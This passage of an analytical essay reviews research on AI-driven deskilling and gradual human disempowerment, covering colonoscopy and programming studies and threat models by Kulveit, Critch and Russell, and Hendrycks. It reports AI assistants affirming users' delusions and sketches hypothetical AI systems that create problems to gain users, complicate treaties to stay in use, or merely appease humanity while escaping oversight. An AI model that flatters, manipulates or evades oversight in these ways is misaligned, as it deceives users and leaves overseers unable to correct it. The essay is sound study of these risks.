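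Based on the model, a summary from the MIT Stone Center recommends a temporary moratorium on AI that gives advice on particular cases, to let general knowledge recover past the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on the accuracy of such advice. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible and instead proposes improving the sharing of validated human knowledge, which the model also supports. A cap would be hard to maintain because anyone who broke it would get better advice right away, while everyone would share the loss of knowledge later.

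A moratorium might also come too late. When the elasticity of effort is high, the model has a tipping point even without AI. If general knowledge had already fallen below that point, a complete ban would not restore it, because people would have too little reason to start learning again unless somebody paid them to.

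## What studies show about delegation and human understanding

If reliance on AI and declining understanding reinforce each other, people who hand work to AI should come to understand that work less. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge predicted a similar effect in automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the routine work and leave the exceptions to a human operator. The operator then has fewer opportunities to practise for those exceptions, as Collins (2026) explains in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*. Operators who had once run the plant by hand could draw on that experience, but Bainbridge pointed out that their successors would lack it.

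If she is right, experts should get worse at work they no longer do, and newcomers who learn alongside the automation should never become as good. Experiments on older technology give this some support. According to Collins, Endsley and Kiris found in 1995 that people who were out of the loop had more trouble detecting an automated system's errors and stepping in than people who did the same task by hand. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people with an imperfect decision aid did worse than people with none. The evidence on modern AI is more mixed.

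### Experienced doctors without their AI

The best-known study of experts concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The clinics then used it on only some days, so the researchers could see how doctors who were used to AI performed without it.

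The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before doctors began using the AI with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The size of the fall is highly uncertain, as the data are compatible with anything from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

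The researchers did not assign doctors or patients to the two periods at random. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that the patients also differed in other ways, and notes that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could affect how much they found. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation, and identifies the colonoscopy study as the only one with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed, at about six per hundred examinations in both periods.

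If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials could also overstate the benefit of AI. Randomized trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it, but some of that difference may come from a decline in their unassisted work. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility, though Zhou thinks it is hard to support without looking closely at the design of each trial.

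A later and larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations in the first phase and 27.2 percent in the last. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent after they stopped using it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure was about the same as the first, so these doctors had neither lost skill nor learned from the AI.

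The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors probably still had the ability to search hard but had fallen out of the habit. The AI also hadn't helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. Finally, the Norwegian study could have missed a modest decline, since its data on the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp.

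Other studies of colonoscopy are more encouraging. Okumura and colleagues tracked doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found that their unassisted detection rates did not fall, and that the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years whatever tools they use. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

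Even a lapse that ends when the AI is removed would matter in a clinic that uses AI every day, because the doctor is there partly to catch what the AI misses. But spotting adenomas is a narrow skill, and a doctor who overlooks one still knows what adenomas are, why to remove them and how to tell whether a screening program is working.

### Programmers who learn with and without AI

Testing Bainbridge's worry about the next generation requires studying people who do not yet have the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a programming library that lets a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. A random half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, and the other half had only instructions and web search. Afterward, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

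The programmers with AI averaged about 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it averaged about 65 percent. (Anthropic's summary gives the second figure as 67 percent, but the paper's reported difference of 4.15 points out of 27 fits 65 better.) The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be chance. However, everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four people without it ran out of time.

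The people without AI probably learned more because they ran into more errors. They typically hit three, compared with one in the AI group, and many of their errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so they had to learn this to continue.

What people did with the AI seems to have mattered as much as whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group's screens and sorted most of the participants by how they had used the assistant:

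| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

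People who asked the AI to explain things did about as well as those who worked without it. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions might have learned more anyway.

The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people right afterward, whereas professional skill takes months or years to build. The participants had no particular reason to want to learn Trio. The assistant was a chat program built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from systems that do whole tasks without help. They did not compare AI help with help from a human colleague, which might also have kept people from making mistakes they would have learned from.

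In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 percent of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and after clearer warnings about 25 percent still did. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and record screens to get a group that worked without it. Future researchers are likely to face the same problem, and as AI spreads, it will become harder to find out what people can do without it.

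The AI group was weakest at recognizing faulty code and working out why it fails, which are skills they would need to check the AI's work. They would not need to remember how to use Trio if an AI system reliably did it for them.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a repeated finding that AI improves people's performance on the task at hand but leaves their later unassisted ability unchanged or lower, though much depends on how they interact with it. In one study that Shen and Tamkin discuss, consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

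Some people do learn with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) examined the practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. They practised on a website that does not prevent AI use, and some went on to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns suggest that these contests select for people who use AI to add to their practice over people who use it as a substitute. Because the study was observational, it cannot establish how much either habit changed anyone's skill, but it suggests that a supervised test can distinguish between people whose AI-assisted work looks the same.

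Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do. Some reported learning new skills with it, and many said they could now take on work that used to be beyond them. The survey did not test how well they understood that work, so it is better evidence of an increase in what developers do than in what they know.

### Trust and judgment

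Learning aside, people may think less about work that AI has done. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025) and collected 936 examples of how they used AI at work. The workers reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. They also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to checking and combining it.

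This study relies on people's memories of their own thinking. It also can't show that trusting AI makes people think less, because people may trust it most on easy tasks that need little thought. Reduced effort also isn't the same as reduced ability. For example, a manager who skims a routine report from a reliable assistant may be using her time well.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Since they could seldom tell from a transcript whether this had happened, they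 mostly measured the potential for it. They had a Claude model rate each relevant conversation, and in a separate check its ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95 percent of the time.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made something up, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those on software development. The AI agreed emphatically with what users already believed, for instance that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, more often than it invented falsehoods. About one conversation in 2,000 showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. The researchers think that is an underestimate, because people may never realize they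 were misled, or may not come back to tell the AI.

Moderate and severe cases seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, at least in conversations that users submitted as feedback. The researchers do not know why, and the kind of person who submits feedback may have changed. Users rated these conversations above average, so a developer who trained an assistant to earn high ratings could unintentionally make it worse for people's judgment.

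This is useful evidence about judgment in private life, but it reveals little about whether people understand the systems they depend on. The rating scheme treats help with technical tasks as harmless, and an initial filter discards purely technical conversations. If an engineer at the battery factory let an AI system redesign the coating line and approved the result without understanding it, her conversation would probably count as unproblematic. The low rate for software development therefore doesn't show that programmers understand the code they accept.

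Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to gradual disempowerment. They expect teams of people and AI to outcompete people working alone before AI systems compete with people directly. If those teams' work doesn't reflect what their human members value, competition could spread that work through the economy while people still appear to be in charge.

### Evidence from companies

Few researchers have studied whole organizations. The most detailed account, *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), summarizes the findings of an MIT working group that interviewed people at more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing between 2023 and 2025. Where companies introduced generative AI, employees tended to move from doing a task to supervising it, much as machinists did when their mills became computer-controlled. One insurer, for example, planned to have its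 field agents judge a property's risk by reviewing an AI summary instead of searching through documents.

The group found no consistent effect on the skills jobs required. Some applications were meant to let novices do expert work, while others needed at least as much expertise as before. At a drug company that used AI to draft documents for regulators, an experienced employee could check and correct a draft, but a novice could not have told whether to trust it. Armstrong and Shah conclude that society may need to train more experts in such fields, even if employers want fewer beginners for now.

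One financial company worried that employees who used AI were working together less. Asking colleagues for their expertise takes time, but it is also how people come to understand one another's work. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a small interview study, reports the same change among junior programmers. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about business rules and the overall design of a system. Most thought they learned less deeply this way, though a few had made it a rule never to use code they did not understand.

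Armstrong and Shah also report that AI tools have coincided with slower hiring of junior software engineers. They can't tell whether companies already need fewer juniors or only expect to. If companies only expect to, this would be a real case of the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The companies had trouble telling whether AI was helping them. Many first measured success by how many employees used a tool, and later by how many hours it saved. The working group found no company with a method for assessing what employees gained from using general-purpose AI tools as they pleased. Most companies also stopped building their own AI applications and bought them from suppliers, which gave them less reason to develop expertise.

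These findings have major limitations. The interviewers often spoke to managers rather than the people whose jobs had changed, and they did not test anyone's understanding. The companies were mostly large, established firms in the early stages of adoption, and they only began discussing AI agents near the end of the research.

Supervision protects a company only if the supervisors notice mistakes. In an August 2026 position paper described in EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people who repeatedly have to approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to AI agents, and they present it as a concern, not a measured effect. AI can produce code faster than it can reliably judge it,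 and the judging falls to the Microsoft developers whom Choudhuri surveyed. A company could test its reviewers by adding known faults to AI-written code and counting how many they catch. Armstrong and Shah recommend something similar for office work, modeled on the random extra screenings at airports.

Checking could become a constraint in science too. Armstrong and Shah point out that AI may suggest many new techniques and medicines, but these will lead to breakthroughs only if there are enough experts to interpret and test them.

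Such a backlog would look a little like the growing pile of unrepaired faults in the earlier illustration, but it would be much less worrying because scientists would know which ideas they had not tested. The danger would come if they cleared the backlog by accepting results that nobody had properly checked.

### From lost skills to lost comprehension

People can lose a skill without their society losing comprehension. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. Like Weber's streetcar passengers, these people depend on specialists who still understand the system. Similarly, every doctor in the Polish study could have become worse at finding adenomas without any loss of medical knowledge about bowel cancer.

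Society could also lose comprehension without anyone losing a skill, for instance if the AI system at the battery factory rebuilt the production lines on principles that the engineers had never learned. A test of the engineers' skills would not reveal this loss, or whether the factory was still training new engineers.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* calls part of this problem the "stock–formation gap". Existing statistics track how people use the skills they already have much better than they track whether the next generation is acquiring any. The paper argues that if AI were eroding learning on a large scale, the usual measurements would be slow to reveal it, but it does not argue that such erosion has been shown.

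To close the gap, researchers would have to test teams on the systems society depends on, because no one person understands a whole system. Each year they could draw a random sample of important systems, such as a regional power grid, a hospital's scheduling software and a welfare agency's rules for deciding claims. For each one, they would assemble the best team available and give it the system's records and enough time. The team would try to predict how the system would respond to unfamiliar conditions, pick out the harmful changes from a set of proposals, and alter the system or shut it down safely in a simulation. These tasks correspond to the three grades of comprehension.

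Each team would need to do this with and without AI. If teams did steadily better with AI and steadily worse without it, their understanding would increasingly depend on the AI's account of the system. The researchers would also have to record how many people in the country could have served on the team and how old they were, since a team of excellent engineers in their sixties may have no successors. To find out whether AI caused any decline, the researchers could compare similar sites that adopted it at different times, preferably in a random order.

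Such tests would be expensive, though airlines and nuclear plants already put their operators through simulated emergencies. They would also tend to overestimate what people understand. Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. A system that people no longer understand is likely to have more such faults.

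## Where comprehension appears in the gradual disempowerment analysis

Even if such tests showed that teams understood less every year, they would not show that this was why people were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues explain the loss of influence almost entirely without reference to what people understand. Their paper does mention incomprehension repeatedly, sometimes as an obstacle to keeping control and sometimes as part of life after losing it.

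### Six claims about replacement

Their argument consists of six claims, which run roughly as follows:

1. People take part in large systems such as the economy and the state, and these systems mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep the systems that way by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and by supplying labor and thought that the systems cannot do without.
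3. If the systems come to rely less on human labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so one that stops serving people can make the others worse.
6. If several systems drift far enough, people end up disempowered, perhaps so badly that they cannot keep themselves alive.

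None of these claims mentions comprehension. The third comes closest, because human thought includes understanding, but it concerns whether institutions need people to think for them. The owners of the battery factory could stop consulting their engineers even if the engineers still understood every part of the factory. The fourth claim resembles Christiano's argument about proxies, but omits the stage where patching becomes too hard for people. According to the paper's summary, the arrival of "more competitive machine alternatives to humans" in almost every social role drives the process.

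Kulveit and colleagues also ask whether people would notice what was happening and join forces to stop it. Their main answer is that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence governments and public opinion, which then make further replacement easier. This argument does not depend on a loss of comprehension, because people could understand every step and still be unable to stop it.

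Jedlička complains that such scenarios lack opposition, and in particular that feedback in this account and in Kasirzadeh's only ever makes matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues do consider some ways of pushing back, but argue that these can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could afford to live, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. That is a good reason to be careful about redistribution, though it does not show that every response would backfire.

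### Explicit control and implicit alignment

The second claim separates explicit control from implicit alignment. Explicit control is what people do deliberately to steer an institution, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or giving money to a cause. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they cannot run without people.

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to illustrate implicit alignment. A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages and she has wages to spend. Nobody has to intend this result. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and payments for labor about 60 percent. Governments have similarly needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultural practices that ruined the communities following them have tended to die out.

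Voting against a policy or boycotting a company is explicit control, and it requires some understanding of what the policy or company does. Implicit alignment mostly works without such understanding, since a coffee drinker gets her coffee whether or not she knows how it was shipped. A loss of comprehension would therefore mainly damage explicit control, while replacing workers damages implicit alignment directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the state's dependence on its citizens may do more than elections to keep it serving them, which helps explain why comprehension plays such a small part in their argument.

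The two are partly connected, because some implicit alignment comes from people who understand what they are doing. Officials use judgment in applying the law, and soldiers can refuse an order they recognize as wrong. When a state replaces a welfare officer with an AI system, it no longer needs her cooperation, but it also loses someone who could see that a rule was producing absurd results. As with the factory's dismissed engineers, the lost understanding is a symptom. But once a state no longer needs its citizens, explicit control is all they have left, so it matters more that they can tell what the state is doing.

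### What people stop understanding, and when

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment for each of the economy, culture and the state. In relative disempowerment, people live as well as before or better, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. The paper compares the relative kind to the present-day position of Indigenous cultures in North America. Many Indigenous artists now produce remarkable work with modern tools and reach a wider audience than before, yet their cultures are marginal within the states around them. This comparison does not require that people fail to understand their society, since those on its margins may understand it very well.

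The table lists the paper's main passages about people not being able to follow what is going on. The roles in the last column are an interpretation, since the paper does not assign any.

| What people cannot follow | Where it comes in the account | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| The work that AI systems do in the economy | Reasons why close oversight may fail | Cause |
| AI systems that regulators might want to bring under labor rules | Incentives to adopt AI | Cause |
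| New cultural dangers, such as very persuasive propaganda bots | Pressures toward AI-made culture | Cause |
| Government decisions and the AI processes behind them | Relative disempowerment | Cause |
| Calculations that take up most of the economy | Relative disempowerment | Symptom |
| The economy as a whole | Absolute disempowerment | Mostly symptom |
| Art and ideas that machines produce | Absolute disempowerment | Mostly symptom |
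| Laws that AI systems draft and interpret | Absolute disempowerment | Cause and symptom |

Incomprehension is most extreme in absolute disempowerment, when Kulveit and colleagues suggest people might resemble cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". The comparison makes incomprehension look like a symptom of disempowerment, because a cow that understood the farm would still be confined there. The paper also describes two other routes to absolute disempowerment in the economy. AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, or supply chains could stop carrying what people need because other uses pay better. In these cases, people who could no longer afford food might understand exactly why.

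The same passage does make a causal claim, that people could not effectively regulate an economy too complex for them to comprehend. That is probably true, but by then people would already have lost most of their economic power. Understanding the economy would help them only if they could still act on what they knew.

In the cultural version, machines produce works and meanings that people can neither fully understand nor take part in. Here too, the incomprehension seems to result from machines making culture for one another. But people also learn about the world largely through networks of AI systems, and may be used as resources in ideological battles they barely grasp. Relying on AI to understand the world could help keep them powerless, because they have little reason to stop fighting if they don't know whose battle it is.

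### Why remedies might fail

Incomprehension has a clearer causal role where people still have power and try to use it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could keep their influence over the economy by closely overseeing AI labor. Citing Christiano's 2019 essay, they argue that the work may be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". Of these three obstacles, only complexity is a problem of comprehension. Inspectors could handle a huge volume of work by checking a random sample, and a regulator could require delays in a market that moved too fast. If the work were too complex, the inspectors would not understand the sample, however long they had.

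Opacity could also speed up the replacement of workers. Employers who hire people have to meet minimum wages and safety standards and pay social contributions, while AI systems have few comparable costs. If regulators find AI too opaque to bring under similar rules, it keeps a price advantage unrelated to how well it works. This effect is probably modest, because a government can tax the computing power an AI system uses without knowing how the system reasons.

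In culture, people need time to learn what to guard against. Societies took decades to recognize the dangers of spam, online radicalization and social media addiction. Kulveit and colleagues call such learned defenses "antibodies" and worry that AI will produce new dangers faster than people can learn to recognize them. People would then fail to acquire understanding, rather than lose understanding they already had.

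The strongest case that lost comprehension plays a causal role comes from the paper's account of government under relative disempowerment. Elections continue and public services work well, but politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Citizens find it hard to understand government decisions and therefore to criticize them. People can question a human official, but an AI system's decision process may be too complex for anyone to review meaningfully, and any review may depend on more AI. If citizens could tell that a system was wrongly refusing benefits, they could vote for someone who promised to fix it. Comprehension would then help preserve control, provided the vote still had an effect. The paper gives reasons to doubt that it would, since such a government needs its citizens less and can predict and block their protests.

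Law is harder to classify. In the absolute version, AI systems write rules to suit machines, and citizens cannot navigate them without AI. Most people already need a lawyer for anything complicated, but one lawyer can check another's advice. A citizen who depends on an AI system for both the advice and the check may have rights she does not know how to use. By the earlier test, her incomprehension is a cause, since she could use those rights if she understood them, assuming a court would still hear her case. It is also a result of excluding people from drafting the rules.

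In their conclusion, Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment may undermine society's usual ways of correcting its course and cause harms that people cannot easily recognize in advance, perhaps leaving them unable to recover. This is the closest they come to treating incomprehension as a point of no return, but they do not say that a lack of understanding would prevent recovery.

### Measuring comprehension and requiring it

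Comprehension is a small part of the paper's proposals. To track disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much widely consumed culture comes from people. Their proposed indicators for politics include the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can comprehend the law.

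This indicator is a proxy, and a government could keep its statutes short by leaving the details to an AI system. Anyone could then read the law, but nobody could tell how it would apply to them. Complexity also rises for other reasons, as it has in tax codes. A more direct test, like those proposed for teams of experts, would have lawyers and ordinary citizens predict how real cases would be decided.

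Kulveit and colleagues also propose requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable, so that people can keep navigating law, science and institutional processes on their own. They further propose developing AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with the competition. This fits awkwardly with the first proposal, which aims to preserve people's comprehension, because delegates would be most useful in matters people could no longer follow. People would then have to judge how well their delegates represented them, perhaps by the results.

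An understandability rule would also face competitive pressure. The paper warns that limits on AI become more tempting to evade the more value they sacrifice. This would presumably apply to the rule if understandable systems performed worse. But *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, cites a technical argument that developers may be able to make systems much easier to interpret with very little loss of performance. If that held for the most capable systems, the rule would be much easier to keep.

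### Comprehension in other structural accounts

Several other writers trace the danger to competition and institutions, but they disagree about how much lost comprehension matters. In Critch and Russell's story, people regain their understanding too late. Companies adopt AI tools that can do a manager's job, and companies that keep human workers fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing come to trade mainly with one another, eventually forming a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The web makes cheap products, and the average quality of life improves. Auditors learn little because the companies leave no records that people can easily read, and even worried board members cannot tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

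Eventually everyone realizes that the companies are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival. By then, their facilities are too well protected and too necessary to shut down easily. In the best case, people shut them down and endure decades of hardship. Incomprehension matters in this story because it delays a response, but regaining understanding does not restore control. Critch and Russell analyze the story in four steps, naming competition, the failure to agree on slowing down, and the companies' independence from people, but not incomprehension.

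Loss of comprehension plays a larger part in two of Critch and Russell's shorter stories. In one, governments use AI software to negotiate treaties. Its developers reward it for being used, so it settles disputes in ways that please the staff involved but make the agreements increasingly complex. The governments come to depend on it to manage them. In the other, employees suspect that their company's automated testing system is gaining users by creating problems for them. An outside audit finds nothing conclusive because the system is too opaque, and the company carries on. Incomprehension is a cause here, because the audit might have forced a change if the auditors had understood the system. Critch and Russell therefore recommend interpretable AI, though they add that auditing companies one at a time would not reveal harm that arises from many companies interacting.

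In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition selects for AI systems that people understand less. He says AI systems will vary, new ones will resemble old ones, and some will spread more than others, which is all that natural selection needs. Developers have already given up transparency for performance. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, whereas AlphaZero, a later program, taught itself to play several games and is much harder to interpret. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on this argument, classes an AI as "selfish" if it helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs, because that reduces human control.

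Lost comprehension is thus an effect of competition that weakens control further. But people in Hendrycks's scenario also give up oversight they could still carry out. They check AI's work carefully at first, then stop to save money after months or years without finding a mistake. Better interpretability tools would not help a company that had dismissed the people who would use them.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, synthetic recordings and documents become so convincing that courts, newspapers and even friends lose their usual ways of checking ordinary facts. Together with mass unemployment, surveillance and insecure devices, this leaves society fragile. A cyberattack on power grids across three continents then sets off the collapse. Distrust makes it harder for people to restore order, though the blackout itself could happen even if people understood the grid perfectly. Kasirzadeh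 also replies to the objection that such a slow build-up would be too complex to track. She thinks monitoring bodies could watch for critical thresholds and early warning signs, which assumes that specialists will still understand society well enough to recognize them.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines AI that always acts in people's best interests and makes better decisions than they do, so people who insist on deciding for themselves have worse lives. People first hand over their decisions, then lose skills such as critical thinking because they stop practicing them. When they begin to give up control, they therefore still understand enough to exercise it.

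Krook compares this future to a conservatorship, in which a judge puts a guardian in charge of a person's affairs. He cites the singer Britney Spears, who lived under one from 2008 to 2021, and reasons that since she took thirteen years to get out of it, humanity might also need a long time to relearn how to run its own life. The example does not support this very well. It is better evidence that a capable person can lack control, since Spears continued to tour and perform during those years and needed a court's decision, not retraining, to regain control of her affairs.

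Lost capacity plays its largest role in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises while neglecting slow structural dangers. In this account, AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make the habit worse. Governments spend their money and expertise on one emergency after another, and the analysts who could have foreseen slower dangers leave or move to crisis work. Elected representatives still approve recommendations, but the systems that produce those recommendations have become "cognitively inaccessible" to people. Publishing how those systems weigh different considerations would not help much, because nobody would have both the expertise and the standing to change the weighting.

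The paper places the point of no return at a threshold of institutional capacity. In its simulations, governments fall below the threshold in 15 to 20 years if they do nothing, and in 25 to 35 years if they give people formal ways to challenge decisions and reserve some attention for high-impact problems. These dates follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real governments. A government below the threshold could still, in theory, rebuild its expertise, but that would take years of spending in competition with crises and AI systems, and the paper predicts that rational institutions would refuse. If so, the main obstacle is money, and a society determined to pay could presumably train experts again.

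## Whether understanding or bargaining leverage keeps people in control

Some writers consider bargaining leverage more important than comprehension for keeping people in control. People have leverage when others need their labor, taxes, spending or obedience. On this view, they will lose control once nobody needs them, however well they understand what is happening. These writers put leverage first because understanding depends partly on leverage. A society trains experts only if somebody is willing to pay for it. Governments pay for education partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax, and a government that drew its revenue from machines would have less reason to fund it.

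### Why powerful institutions look after people

Drago and Laine (2025) make this argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays. They start from the claim that governments and companies look after people out of self-interest, not kindness. People bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that depends on taxes gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools, roads and courts. A software company that needs scarce engineers gives them stock, free meals and a laundry service. The laundry service adds little to revenue, but it may stop an engineer from leaving for a competitor.

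If AI worked better and more cheaply than people, governments and companies would lose their financial reason to invest in people. Governments would tax AI companies instead of workers, and companies would trade mostly with one another. Drago and Laine accept that parents might still want human teachers, but they doubt that anyone would fund the schools, because the state would have no use for the pupils' future labor. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's state revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

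David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a similar argument in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He thinks Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them, and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". In his view, democracy spread because countries that educated and freed their citizens built stronger armies and economies.

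Drago and Laine take an older example from research by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, and the infantrymen gained influence without having to learn any metallurgy. Power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell.

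Being needed isn't enough to protect people. Slave owners needed their slaves' labor but treated them brutally, because the slaves could seldom withhold it. Societies also look after people who have nothing to withhold, such as young children and people with severe disabilities, so affection, custom and law must matter too. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions are slow to change, and claim only that incentives shape societies in the long run. That claim is hard to test because there has been no modern society in which most people weren't needed, though oil states come closest.

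### What happened in oil states

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people. Resource-rich countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine attribute much of this to incentives, since a ruler who lives on oil needs to invest only enough to get it to a port. *The Rentier State*, a blog post about political scientist Michael Ross's work, adds that oil money helps governments buy off opponents and repress the rest. Where extraction takes few workers, people also have few sources of power outside the government.

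One of Drago and Laine's examples is weak. They point out that the Democratic Republic of the Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet almost three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But in the passage they quote, the World Bank blames the poverty on war, instability and authoritarian rule. Also, minerals still in the ground give a ruler no income.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014. Both countries had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had kept the same autocrat since then. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, most people stayed very poor, and the president's small circle kept the oil money.

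Eibl and Hertog expect oil rulers to share as little as they can. They argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, and that this explains the welfare states in most of the Gulf monarchies, especially Oman. People whose labor the state did not need could therefore still have leverage because they could revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would hold with AI. A ruler can take back a concession once the threat passes, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones might make revolt hopeless.

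Democratic institutions seem to help too. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that countries with relatively strong democracies did not. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, and its national fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. Steinar Holden, an adviser to its finance ministry, credits honest officials, working courts and news media that scrutinized the government. This supports the case for both comprehension and leverage, since Norwegians could vote and had people who could tell them what the state was doing with the money. But Norway is an imperfect test, because about 70 percent of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, so it still needs its taxpayers.

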